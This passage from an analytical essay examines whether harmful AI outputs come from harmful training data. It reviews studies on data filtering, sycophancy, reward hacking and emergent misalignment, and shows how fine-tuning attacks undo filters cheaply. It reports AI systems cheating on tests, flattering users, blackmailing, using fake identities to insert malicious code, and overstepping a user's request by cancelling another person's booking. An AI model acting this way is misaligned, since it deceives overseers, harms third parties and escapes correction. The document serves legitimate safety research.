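A developer that knows its corpus is full of racist abuse, and has read that models trained on such text reproduce it, knows enough to take precautions. Developers can reply that they did not foresee a model sending a particular slur to a particular person, which is indeed different from knowing that the corpus contains slurs. But Dan did not know which pedestrian he would hit either. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, rejects the similar argument that a harm was unforeseeable because the exact chain of events behind it was new or obscure. A developer may still escape blame if the precautions would have been more burdensome than anyone could fairly ask.

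The reply is more convincing for harms that developers had no reason to expect from the contents of the corpus. The 2021 warnings covered stereotypes, abuse, explicit pictures and memorised material, and a developer who took them all seriously would still not have predicted the blackmail in Anthropic's tests. Even a perfect record of the training data might not show that a model would make false accusations. A developer learns to expect those by asking its model about real people and checking the answers.

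## Whether harmful outputs come from harmful data

Both sides of this dispute tend to assume that harmful outputs come from harmful material in the training data. If they are right, a model would have produced fewer harmful outputs had its developer removed that material and changed nothing else. Comparing commercial models can't test this, because they differ in many ways besides their data and few developers publish that data. A proper test requires training several models from scratch on datasets that differ only in that material, which is expensive and still rarely done.

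### Image models with more and less unsafe data

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment on image generators. They began with 7.94 million captioned pictures and used a classifier called LlavaGuard to flag unsafe ones in nine categories, including nudity, violence, hate, weapons and self-harm. It flagged about 96,000, or 1.2%. They trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on several versions of the collection, with the same settings and number of training steps. One version had no flagged images and another was the original. For two more, they repeated flagged images until these made up 5% and 9.6% of the total. Each model generated 10,000 pictures, from 9,000 prompts that asked for unsafe content and 1,000 harmless ones, and LlavaGuard classified the results.

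| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe outputs, all prompts | Unsafe outputs, harmless prompts | Unsafe outputs, unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% (original) | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

So unsafe training images cause unsafe outputs. Three other classifiers gave different absolute rates but showed much the same pattern. The gap between the 0% and 1.2% models also remained when Friedrich and colleagues retrained both with different random starting points.

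The effect is smaller than the usual argument implies, though. Removing every flagged image from the original collection lowers the unsafe rate from 20.6% to 16.6%. That is a fall of 4 points out of 20.6, or about a fifth. For every five unsafe pictures from the unfiltered model, the filtered one still produced four. (Friedrich and colleagues also say that filtering removes about 35% of the risk from unsafe prompts, but that figure starts from the 5% model, which saw far more unsafe images than the original collection contained.)

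On harmless prompts, the classifier flagged around 1% of each model's images as unsafe, which is roughly its error rate, so the contaminated model posed no greater risk. The unsafe training images matter when someone asks for something unsafe. That person doesn't have to be a skilled attacker, since many of the test prompts came from sites such as Civitai and reflect what real users type. This gives some support to developers who blame their users, but the request can't be the whole cause, because models trained on more unsafe data produced more unsafe pictures from the same prompts.

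The share of unsafe images in the training data mattered more than the size of the collection. When 1.2% of the images were unsafe, a model trained on one million images produced unsafe outputs about as often as one trained on eight million. When Friedrich and colleagues put all 96,000 flagged images into a collection of one million, the rate of unsafe outputs rose to 26.2%, although the original collection contained the same number of unsafe images. A filter can lower the share in a collection of any size, but removing only some of the unsafe images helped less. On a smaller set of prompts, the unsafe rate was 20.0% with all the flagged images, 18.4% with half of them and 15.6% with none, so removing half brought little more than a third of the benefit of removing them all.

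These averages also combine very different results for different kinds of image. Without the flagged training images, nude pictures fell from 4.5% of all outputs to 2.7%, a drop of 40%. Violent pictures fell by only 9%, and hateful ones did not fall at all. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model must be trained on images of nudity to draw it well, but that whether a scene is humiliating depends on its context.

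### What remains after the filter

LlavaGuard might have missed some unsafe images, which would explain why the filtered model still produced so many. To check, Friedrich and colleagues ran all four classifiers over the training images and discarded every picture that any of them flagged. This removed another 14.7% of the supposedly safe collection, but the retrained model still had an unsafe rate of 13.6%. The original pictures had also come from other AI image generators, so they repeated the test with 1.5 million real web images that LlavaGuard classified as safe. The rate rose to 23.1%, higher than with the unfiltered synthetic pictures.

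They attribute this to the model combining harmless things. A model trained on images of people lying down, kitchen knives and spilled red paint can produce an image of a stabbing, even if none of its training images showed one. This is plausible, but they reached it mostly by ruling out alternatives, and they only partly ruled out the text encoder, the component that turns the prompt into numbers the rest of the model can use, as a source. Friedrich and colleagues used encoders that other people had already trained, on data they had not filtered. When they switched to SafeCLIP, an encoder trained to unlearn unsafe concepts, the rate for the 0% model fell from 16.6% to 9.6%. A model trained on no unsafe images may therefore still draw on harmful material that its encoder learned from.

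The last experiment is the hardest to explain if only harmful data is to blame. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about 3,100 attractive pictures that all four classifiers rated safe. The unsafe rate rose for every model. For the model with the cleanest pretraining data, it rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, which is higher than the unfiltered model's rate before fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that the models became better at making realistic pictures, including unsafe ones. The models with cleaner pretraining data still did better than the others, but by less than before.

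### Stories about AI and the behaviour of AI

Blackmail is a different kind of harm. Anthropic has suggested that Claude learned it from internet text about evil AI, and a few months earlier Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) had tested the general idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One model had ordinary web data. For another, they used a list of blocked terms to remove documents about AI and about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000, which made up about 9% of the pretraining data. Two more had the ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and film plots, in which an AI faces a dilemma. The AI behaves badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

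The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. Tice and colleagues held out the other 1,503 to see whether the effect would spread to situations the documents didn't cover.

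| Pretraining data | Bad choices, covered questions | Bad choices, held-out questions | Bad choices, covered questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad examples throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad examples near the end only | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Good examples throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

A model that picked at random would make the bad choice half the time, so some of these figures are less dramatic than they look. The unfiltered model's 45% is close to chance, and that model also had the strongest tendency to choose whichever option came first. Adding bad examples throughout pretraining raised the rate to 51%, which could mean that the model had become slightly worse or that it was choosing almost at random. Those examples had no effect on the held-out questions. Tice and colleagues got a clear preference for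 bad actions only when they added the examples during the last tenth of pretraining, and that preference carried over to the held-out questions.

Filtering reduced bad choices on the covered questions by about a third. But the filter also removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI, so some of the improvement may not come from removing the bad examples. Most of the removed text, such as a novel about a murderous computer or a research paper warning that AI systems might deceive their makers, is also not harmful in the ordinary sense.

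Adding good examples helped much more than filtering did, and most of the benefit carried over to the held-out questions. If that holds for larger models, the main fault in the data is a shortage of examples of AI systems behaving well in difficult situations. Developers can't blame the internet for that shortage as easily, because they can write the missing documents themselves, as Tice and colleagues did with the help of other models. They also tried stories about friendly AI, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, but these worked much less well than documents about specific dilemmas. That is a reason to doubt that science fiction is especially influential, although a larger model might learn more from stories.

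Tice and colleagues post-trained every model the same way, with supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. They then tested the models with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. Surprisingly, the model with bad examples throughout its pretraining did much better than the unfiltered model, at 21% against 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. The model given bad examples only late in pretraining stayed worse than the unfiltered one, at 42%. More bad text in pretraining therefore doesn't reliably make a model worse after post-training, and the timing of that text may matter as much as the amount.

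These results come from small models, with one training run of each kind, answering multiple-choice questions. The models' safety training dealt mostly with harmful user requests, not with deception or power-seeking by AI. The experiment shows that text about AI can influence how a model says it would act, but it can't show how much of any commercial model's behaviour comes from such text.

### How harmless text can produce harm

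A language model can combine harmless material into a harmful output. Suppose it was trained on thousands of accurate court reports, many of which give a convicted person's name and job, and on a school website that lists a teacher. If a user asks what crime the teacher committed, the model might answer "theft", because pretraining rewards likely text whether or not it is true. The accusation is false and damaging, but every document behind it may be true and lawful, so a developer could remove all libel from the training data and still have this problem.

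A model can similarly produce dangerous instructions by combining steps from several respectable papers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points to research in which language models inferred general knowledge from information scattered across their training data. It leaves open whether unsafe capabilities can emerge in practice from data that a filter has approved. People usually label documents one at a time, and this kind of harm may not be visible in any single document. To prevent it, a developer might have to remove most of the material on a subject, including the useful parts.

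A habit that is sensible in ordinary text can become a fault in an assistant. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that base models lean towards an answer if the prompt includes someone's claim that it is right. A professor's claim affects their answers more than a claim from a stranger who is nearly always wrong. This is reasonable to learn from the web, where experts are often right, but it causes trouble when a user states a mistaken belief about their medication.

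### Flattery

Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with users against the evidence sycophancy, and they have disagreed about which stage of training causes it. Yao and colleagues think this is partly because most studies count how often a model changes its answer, which mixes up how strongly the user's claim influences the model with how sure the model was to begin with. They measure the two separately. The model's lead is

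$$\text{gap} = \log p(\text{own answer}) - \log p(\text{suggested answer})$$

and the push is the amount by which the suggestion shrinks that gap. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose one model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the suggested one 10%, a gap of about 2.1, while another gives them 50% and 30%, a gap of about 0.5. A push of 1 changes the second model's answer but not the first's, although both were equally open to influence.

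Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models from five families, at different stages of training. Every base model deferred to claims in the prompt, and post-training hardly changed whose claims the models gave more weight. Post-training did make the models much more confident in their answers, so they often changed those answers less in this test, even though the claims influenced them no less.

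By contrast, the later training that was supposed to improve the models seems to have introduced the tendency to give in during a conversation. After a model had answered correctly, the researchers replied that they didn't think that was right and asked if it was sure. Base models mostly kept their answers. The released assistants abandoned more than half of the answers they had held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. These were small models giving single-letter answers, so the exact rates may not apply to the best current systems.

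Human feedback is an obvious suspect, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how it could do this. In an idealised version of RLHF, the trained model's probability of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before this stage, $r$ is the reward model's score and $\beta$ sets how hard the training pushes towards high scores. The training thus makes high-scoring answers more common among those the model could already give. Say that a model endorses a user's false belief 20% of the time, and that the scores give every agreeing answer twice the weight of a correction. Agreement then rises to 0.4 out of 1.2, or 33%. If the earlier model never agreed with false beliefs, this step would have nothing to amplify.

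Training on human ratings can give extra weight to agreement if the raters like to see the user agreed with or share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues had publicly available reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many prompts that contained a false belief. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring answers then increased agreement with the false belief on those prompts and reduced it on the others. Human feedback can therefore also teach a model to correct people, depending on the ratings.

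It isn't the only cause, though. Yao and colleagues found that in the Tülu 3 model family, the version with only supervised fine-tuning gave in most often, and training on preferences reduced the problem. In OLMo 2, another family they tested, each training stage made it worse. Flattery seems to depend more on the particular examples and ratings a developer uses than on any one method.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* recounts that in April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, after people outside the company found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The previous version had not needed to be withdrawn, so the difference is hard to attribute to data from the web.

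### Olson's "original sin"

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking. If a programming task gives a high score whenever the code passes a set of tests, the model may learn to alter the tests. It needs no examples of cheating to learn this, because it tries many things and training makes whatever scored well more likely.

In *AI's original sin is written into its training* (2026), the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson argues that the deeper fault in today's AI is reinforcement learning, which makes models polite and helpful but also drives them to look for shortcuts, including flattery and deception. She says no amount of instruction in good conduct has fixed this. She quotes Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligent AI, who says that reinforcement learning "rewards passing the test by any means necessary."

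In one of her examples, the British government's AI Security Institute gave a cybersecurity challenge to an Anthropic model that lacked its usual safeguards against hacking. The model looked up the people who maintained an open-source project, invented identities to gain their trust and tried to insert malicious code. The institute's staff then stopped the test. In another, a man in Australia asked an agent running on Claude to move him up the waiting list for a gym class, and the agent cancelled the booking of the person at the top. In a third, the research organisation METR told an OpenAI model not to cheat, and the model cheated as often as before.

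Olson is right that a score based only on results rewards a dishonest success as much as an honest one. But none of these cases shows that reinforcement learning was the cause. All three models had also gone through pretraining, and nobody compared them with versions that had skipped reinforcement learning, as Friedrich and colleagues compared image models with and without unsafe data. The Anthropic model could presumably invent a plausible software developer because its pretraining data included so much writing by real ones. Reinforcement learning may explain the model's propensity to use that ability to win the challenge without explaining where the ability came from.

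"Original sin" is also an odd name for the problem, because people are supposed to inherit original sin, whereas developers set up the scoring for each model they train. If Olson is right about the cause, her argument is more damaging to developers than the complaint about web data, to which they can at least reply that other people wrote the web.

### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, researchers reported an effect they call emergent misalignment, which fits neither explanation neatly. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant supplied insecure code without mentioning it. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to say that AI should enslave humans, to praise Nazi ideology and to give dangerous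 advice to people who had asked innocent questions. It gave such answers to 20% of a selected set of questions, compared with 0% before the fine-tuning. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

Comparisons in "Emergent Misalignment" suggest that insecure code alone doesn't make a model broadly misaligned. Models trained on secure code behaved normally, as did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. The misalignment seems to come from examples that show an assistant harming someone who trusts it. In another experiment, the fine-tuning data was lists of numbers generated by a model that had been instructed to be evil, and the lists often included numbers such as 666 and 911. Training on these also produced some misalignment, mostly when the test questions resembled the training format.

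The immediate cause is a small amount of bad data in fine-tuning, but that data contains nothing about Nazis or enslaving humanity, so the rest must come from somewhere else. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) proposes that it comes from pretraining, where models learn to act like many different sorts of people, or personas, some of them careless or dishonest. On this account, fine-tuning on bad code strengthens a pattern of activity inside the model that corresponds to a misaligned persona, and the model then answers other questions in that persona too. Betley and colleagues also produced the effect in a base model, so it doesn't depend on earlier safety training.

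However, *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that training on insecure code breaks down a model's normal assistant persona instead of replacing it with a villain. In its experiment, GPT-4o and other models answered a questionnaire about moral values while playing eight toxic characters, such as a vengeful prison guard. None of the characters' answers matched those of models trained on insecure code. Eight characters are a small sample, but OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* also found that some features of the original assistant become weaker, and that strengthening them again can restore good behaviour.

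If bad characters from pretraining are to blame, changing the pretraining data should change how far the misbehaviour spreads. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested this with small models in an artificial world, varying how much of the pretraining data showed the unwanted behaviour. When more of the data showed it, later training on one bad task had a larger effect on other tasks, relative to its effect on that task. This measure of spread rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. Tice and colleagues, however, worked with real language and found that pretraining on text about well-behaved AI did not protect their models against emergent misalignment. Nobody has yet shown which part of a web-scale dataset, if any, a developer would have to remove to prevent it.

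### When the data is to blame

The claim that harmful outputs come from harmful data is most nearly true of explicit images. Removing flagged pictures from the training data makes a model noticeably less likely to produce nudity, although it keeps much of that ability through harmless pictures and the text encoder. Slurs are probably similar in that a model has to learn the words somewhere. But a model that knows a slur need not use it, and in earlier experiments removing toxic text gave no lasting protection, so the data better explains how a model knows slurs than why it uses them.

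When a model gives dangerous technical instructions, its knowledge comes from its training data, but much of that data may be ordinary science. Calling those science texts harmful confuses what they contain with what someone could do with them.

Harmful data is a poor explanation for a model's false accusations, except when the model repeats a libel from its training data. When the model invents an accusation, the developer would do better to look at how readily the model answers questions about people it has little information about, a tendency that later training can influence.

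Harmful data mostly doesn't explain flattery and reward hacking. Base models already defer to claims and have learned how people deceive each other, but whether an assistant gives in to a user or cheats on a task depends heavily on what the developer rewards. Developers and the people they pay supply the examples, ratings and scoring, so developers have little basis for blaming an outside source for the harm.

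Misconduct by AI agents is the hardest harm to trace to a cause. Text about AI can change what a model says it would do, training rewards can favour cheating, and training on a few thousand bad examples can make a model behave badly on unrelated tasks. These causes can combine, so finding one in the web data doesn't rule out another in the developer's own training.

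## Whether the harmful data could have been removed beforehand

A developer deserves blame for a harmful output only if it had a reasonable alternative, and the most obvious one is to delete harmful text before pretraining. Filtering on this scale is possible, since Reflection discarded more than nine-tenths of Beam's text in routine cleaning. Filtering for harm is harder because the filter has to find the dangerous material without removing too much useful text, and the model has to end up less harmful as a result.

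### How a filter finds harmful text

Filtering often starts with a word list. A program searches each document for terms such as the names of dangerous pathogens and keeps any document that has none of them. The rest go to a classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples to score how likely a text is to be harmful. The developer sets a threshold and deletes every document that scores above it. Searching for words costs almost nothing, so the word list saves money because the classifier only has to be run on a fraction of the collection.

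Recall is the share of the harmful material that the filter removes. Precision is the share of the removed material that really is harmful:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{harmful tokens removed}}{\text{all harmful tokens}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{harmful tokens removed}}{\text{all tokens removed}}$$

Suppose a developer has a trillion tokens of training data, of which 0.01%, or 100 million, are harmful. A filter with 95% recall removes 95 million of these and leaves 5 million. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless text, it discards about 10 billion harmless tokens. Less than 1% of what it removes is then harmful, even though its error rate is low, because the data contains far more harmless text than harmful text.

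A filter for weapons biology makes most of its mistakes on ordinary biology, so the 10 billion tokens lost out of a trillion may include a large part of one useful subject. Losing that many at random would hardly matter. The developer can adjust the threshold, but reducing one kind of error increases the other. A lower threshold might raise recall to 99% and the false-positive rate to 5%, which would leave 1 million harmful tokens and discard 50 billion good ones.

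Nobody can measure recall directly on a web-sized collection, since that would require knowing where all the harmful text is. Developers estimate it on labelled samples, which can mislead them. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic built filters for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which they describe in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They tested their classifiers on documents written by Claude. The best classifier used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had an F1 score (a single number that combines precision and recall) of 0.96, against 0.94 for a much smaller model. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so they tried using it as a second step after the small model. A model pretrained on data filtered this way did slightly better on weapons questions than one pretrained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues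 suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from the synthetic test documents.

The small classifier worked better alone. Filtering with it cut the model's accuracy on the weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost a third of its advantage over guessing. The model did not get significantly worse on any of the other tests.

### "Deep Ignorance"

The most thorough public test of filtering for dangerous knowledge is *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025). They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological weapons. Another language model built the word list for the filter by picking out key terms from 24,453 biology documents. According to a blog post, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, by EleutherAI, the research group that led the work, the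 list had about 6,000 terms and the training collection had more than 400 million documents.

About 92% of the documents had fewer than two of the listed terms and were kept without being checked by the classifier. Running the classifier on the others took 0.83% as much computing as training the model. O'Brien and colleagues also tried a stricter and cruder filter that skipped the classifier and deleted every document with two or more listed terms. This removed 8.4% of the main collection, and much of the deleted text was presumably ordinary biology.

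The researchers measured the effect with multiple-choice questions about subjects close to bioweapons, such as which mutations appeared when a bird flu virus began to spread through the air between mammals. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of these questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. So the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a second test in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test, and filtering did not noticeably reduce their general knowledge.

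The researchers then attacked the models with adversarial fine-tuning, further training meant to restore the missing knowledge. A few hundred steps of such training can usually undo safeguards added after pretraining, but the filtered models showed substantial resistance to attacks of up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of biology text. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can train them further and the developer can't take them back.

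The filter failed, however, when the prompt contained the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the model the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well because they could still use information in the prompt. A method that suppresses knowledge after pretraining did help, but no defence they tried worked against fine-tuning combined with a relevant passage in the prompt. The researchers point out that someone who can find the right paper can also read it without the model's help. But a model that can explain the paper could still help someone who doesn't understand it.

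A filter can also fail. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites a study that found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. The reason is hard to determine because developers seldom publish how much data they removed or how much computing power they used to find it. A developer's statement that it filtered its data is therefore weak evidence of care unless the developer also reports what harmful knowledge the trained model still contained.

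### Filtering single words

Deleting a whole document discards useful text when only a sentence or two is dangerous, and document filtering can also miss dangerous sentences in documents that are otherwise harmless. GPT-2 learned some basic French from English web pages that quoted French phrases. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, mention this as a reason to filter individual tokens instead.

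Their classifier reads the text on both sides of each token, since "virus" means different things in a medical journal and a computer manual. They tried two ways of handling flagged tokens. In the first, the model still reads the token but isn't trained to predict it. The second also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

Rathi and Radford removed medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was too small to show real ability with weapons. They tried to preserve biology. They expressed the damage as a compute slowdown. With the placeholder method, the slowdown for their largest model was about 7,000-fold, meaning that an unfiltered model could predict medical text equally well with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. Filtering whole documents gave a slowdown of only about 30-fold. Both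 figures grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging for developers of larger ones. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one, when asked about bone cysts, replied that they "are a type of bacteria". The models also lost a little knowledge of biology.

Critics of filtering have worried that a model trained without data on a subject can't learn to refuse questions about it. To test this, Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model with placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The model whose training data had whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. So filtering can help or hinder later safety training, depending on how the developer filters.

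They think the token-filtered model succeeds because it only has to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That would also explain why it had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, both of which were missing from its training data. A developer who wanted the model to refuse questions about making a virus more contagious but answer questions about treating an infection could not rely on this difference in familiarity if the filter had removed both subjects.

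Medicine is a convenient substitute because it is a large subject with plenty of tests. Weapons knowledge is a much smaller target and overlaps heavily with research that saves lives. Rathi and Radford also found that even a few more labeling errors make filtering much less effective, although a developer can make up for a poor classifier by deleting more data and training a larger model. The 7,000-fold figure shows how well the method can work under good conditions, but it doesn't measure how much safer a commercial model would be.

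### Putting the knowledge back for $80

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) reports how few resources an attacker needs to reverse the effect of a filter. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of sentences. Biologists use them to predict things such as how a mutation will affect a protein, and the same predictions could help someone design a more dangerous virus. Developers usually publish the parameters of these models, and some have already removed viral data from the training set as a precaution.

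Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. Filtering out the viral proteins worked moderately well. The unfiltered models became much better at predicting the effects of viral mutations as they grew, while the filtered models improved only about 36% as much. Both did equally well on other proteins. But filtering mainly worsened predictions about retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and barely affected predictions about the family that includes influenza.

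Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the missing proteins. Restoring even the largest model's ability to model viral proteins took $47 to $79 of computing. They also estimate that reversing the filter in "Deep Ignorance" would cost less than $100. Ten thousand steps of training take only about 17 hours on two specialised chips.

O'Brien and colleagues partly anticipated this. They concede that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands, but they expect good data to be harder to get. The dataset they used in their attack, along with its companion datasets and tests, cost more than $200,000 to build, and that material is only a fairly harmless substitute for real weapons knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues accept that an attacker may lack a suitable dataset or the skill to use it. However, attackers can get viral protein sequences from public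 databases.

How much this weakens the case for filtering depends on whom the developer wants to stop. A filter won't stop a well-equipped laboratory from restoring the knowledge in an open-weight model, but it may stop someone who only knows how to download the model and type questions. The objection is weaker for models that run only on the developer's own computers, because outsiders can't train them freely. And if the filter costs less than 1% of the training budget, the fact that determined experts could get around it is a poor reason to refuse it.

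### The case for keeping bad data

Some researchers think that deleting bad data is a mistake. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested this for low-quality text. They took a sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions of it. They then trained models of different sizes on each version until further training stopped helping or they ran out of computing power. Small models did better on filtered text. But models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered sample once they had gone over the text enough times. Sufficiently large models even gained from extra documents whose words had been shuffled into random order, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

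Mohri and colleagues predict that the same could happen with a full collection of 240 trillion tokens at around $10^{30}$ calculations. That is enough to train a trillion-parameter model on the whole collection about 700 times, so few developers will have that much compute soon. More importantly, their filters selected for things like English text and little repetition, and they judged the models by how well they predicted ordinary text. A page of working instructions for a nerve agent may well make a model better at predicting text, but that is not a reason to keep it. Their result still matters for safety filters, because if even junk is useful to a large model, the harmless text that these filters remove by mistake is more useful than developers used to think.

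Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) make a more direct argument in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, which made up as much as 25% of the total. Their idea was that a model trained on plenty of abuse will represent it internally as a distinct concept, which a developer can then suppress without disturbing much else. If abuse is rare in the training data, its representation may overlap with those of unrelated concepts.

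They tested this mainly with steering, a technique that shifts a model's internal activity away from a concept while it writes. An automated tool rated the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100. These are the results for prompts about minority groups:

| Method applied after pretraining | No 4chan posts | 10% 4chan posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
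| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Without correction, the model that Li and colleagues trained partly on 4chan posts was more toxic than the one trained without them, but it was less toxic after every correction they tried. With weak steering, the difference was large and the model's general ability hardly suffered. With supervised fine-tuning, which nearly every developer uses, the difference was under two points. The benefit of steering began to shrink once 4chan posts made up more than about 10% of the training data.

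A developer could cite this as a reason for leaving abuse in the data, but only if it also does the later alignment work. The benefit is also less secure in an open-weight model, because anyone with the parameters can leave the steering off. The model trained with 4chan data is then worse than the one trained without it.

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that models trained without toxic documents wrote less toxic text but were also worse at recognising it, which makes them less useful for moderating a forum. Filtering for quality made models write more toxic text, so a developer can't assume that ordinary data cleaning will make a model less toxic.

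These findings seem to contradict "Deep Ignorance", where removing data made models safer. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because only some kinds of misbehavior require precise information. A model can learn a propensity such as rudeness from almost any large sample of human writing, whereas to answer a technical question about a virus, it needs particular facts that appear in only a few documents, so removing those documents works. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits the image experiments by Friedrich and colleagues, in which filtering reduced nudity much more than hatefulness.

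### Whose text the filters remove

Filters for offensive language have also removed writing by people they were not meant to exclude. C4, a widely used collection of web text, left out every page containing any word from a list of "bad" words. The list was first compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting those words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) found that the list had removed about 30 million pages. Only 31% of a sample of these pages fell into groups that were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, law or politics.

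Dodge and colleagues then used a statistical model to guess which variety of English each page was in. The word list had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. In a small sample of removed pages that used the word "gay", 36% were neither offensive nor sexual, and several discussed subjects such as same-sex marriage. O'Brien and colleagues cite both this study and Xu and colleagues (2021) on cultural bias in deciding what content is unacceptable.

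A model trained on data that leaves out some groups of people will probably serve them less well. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists to filter web text at all. That seems too strong for a list of pathogen names, especially when a classifier checks the flagged pages. The advice is sound for insults, because the same word can be a slur from one speaker and friendly from another.

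A developer could deserve blame for filtering badly as well as for not filtering. For example, a company harms a group if it removes two-fifths of the pages in that group's dialect to spare itself embarrassment.

### Teaching a model to be bad at something

Deletion leaves a model ignorant, but it doesn't stop the model from learning the subject later. In November 2026, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make that later learning harder. They removed the most medical fifth of their training text, again using medicine as the stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Then, after every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, they took one step of training in reverse on some of the removed documents. In simplified form, the reverse step is

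$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla_\theta L_F(\theta)$$

where $L_F$ is the model's loss on the medical documents, $\eta$ is the usual step size and $c$ sets how much larger the reverse step is. Ordinary training subtracts this last term to make the loss smaller. Adding it makes the model worse at predicting medical text.

With suppression, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to bring the largest model, which had about a billion parameters, up to the level of an unfiltered model. With filtering alone, the attacker needed only 0.10 million, about a twentieth as much. For the smallest model, suppression only tripled the amount needed, which suggests that the method works better on larger models. General ability fell very little, though ability in biology fell more.

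Two million tokens is still only about fifteen or twenty novels' worth of text. When Glarou and Jaggi tested the attacked models on medical questions instead of medical text, the advantage over filtering single tokens had disappeared by the end of the attack. The method looks promising, but no developer could have used it before late 2026, and it does not yet prevent an attacker from recovering the knowledge.

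### Knowledge with an off switch

A more sympathetic reason for developers to keep dangerous knowledge in the training data is that some people need it. A laboratory working on vaccines may want the virology that a filter would remove. Training one model for the laboratory and another for everyone else would double the cost of pretraining, which is the most expensive part of the work.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way around this, developed with Anthropic. For each sensitive subject, the method adds a small group of extra neurons, called a module, to every layer of the model. When the model trains on virology, it can use everything it has learned to make predictions, but most of the new learning goes into the virology module because the method often freezes the general parameters. The developer can then delete that module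 from the public version and keep it in the laboratory's version. With four modules, a single training run can produce 16 versions of the model.

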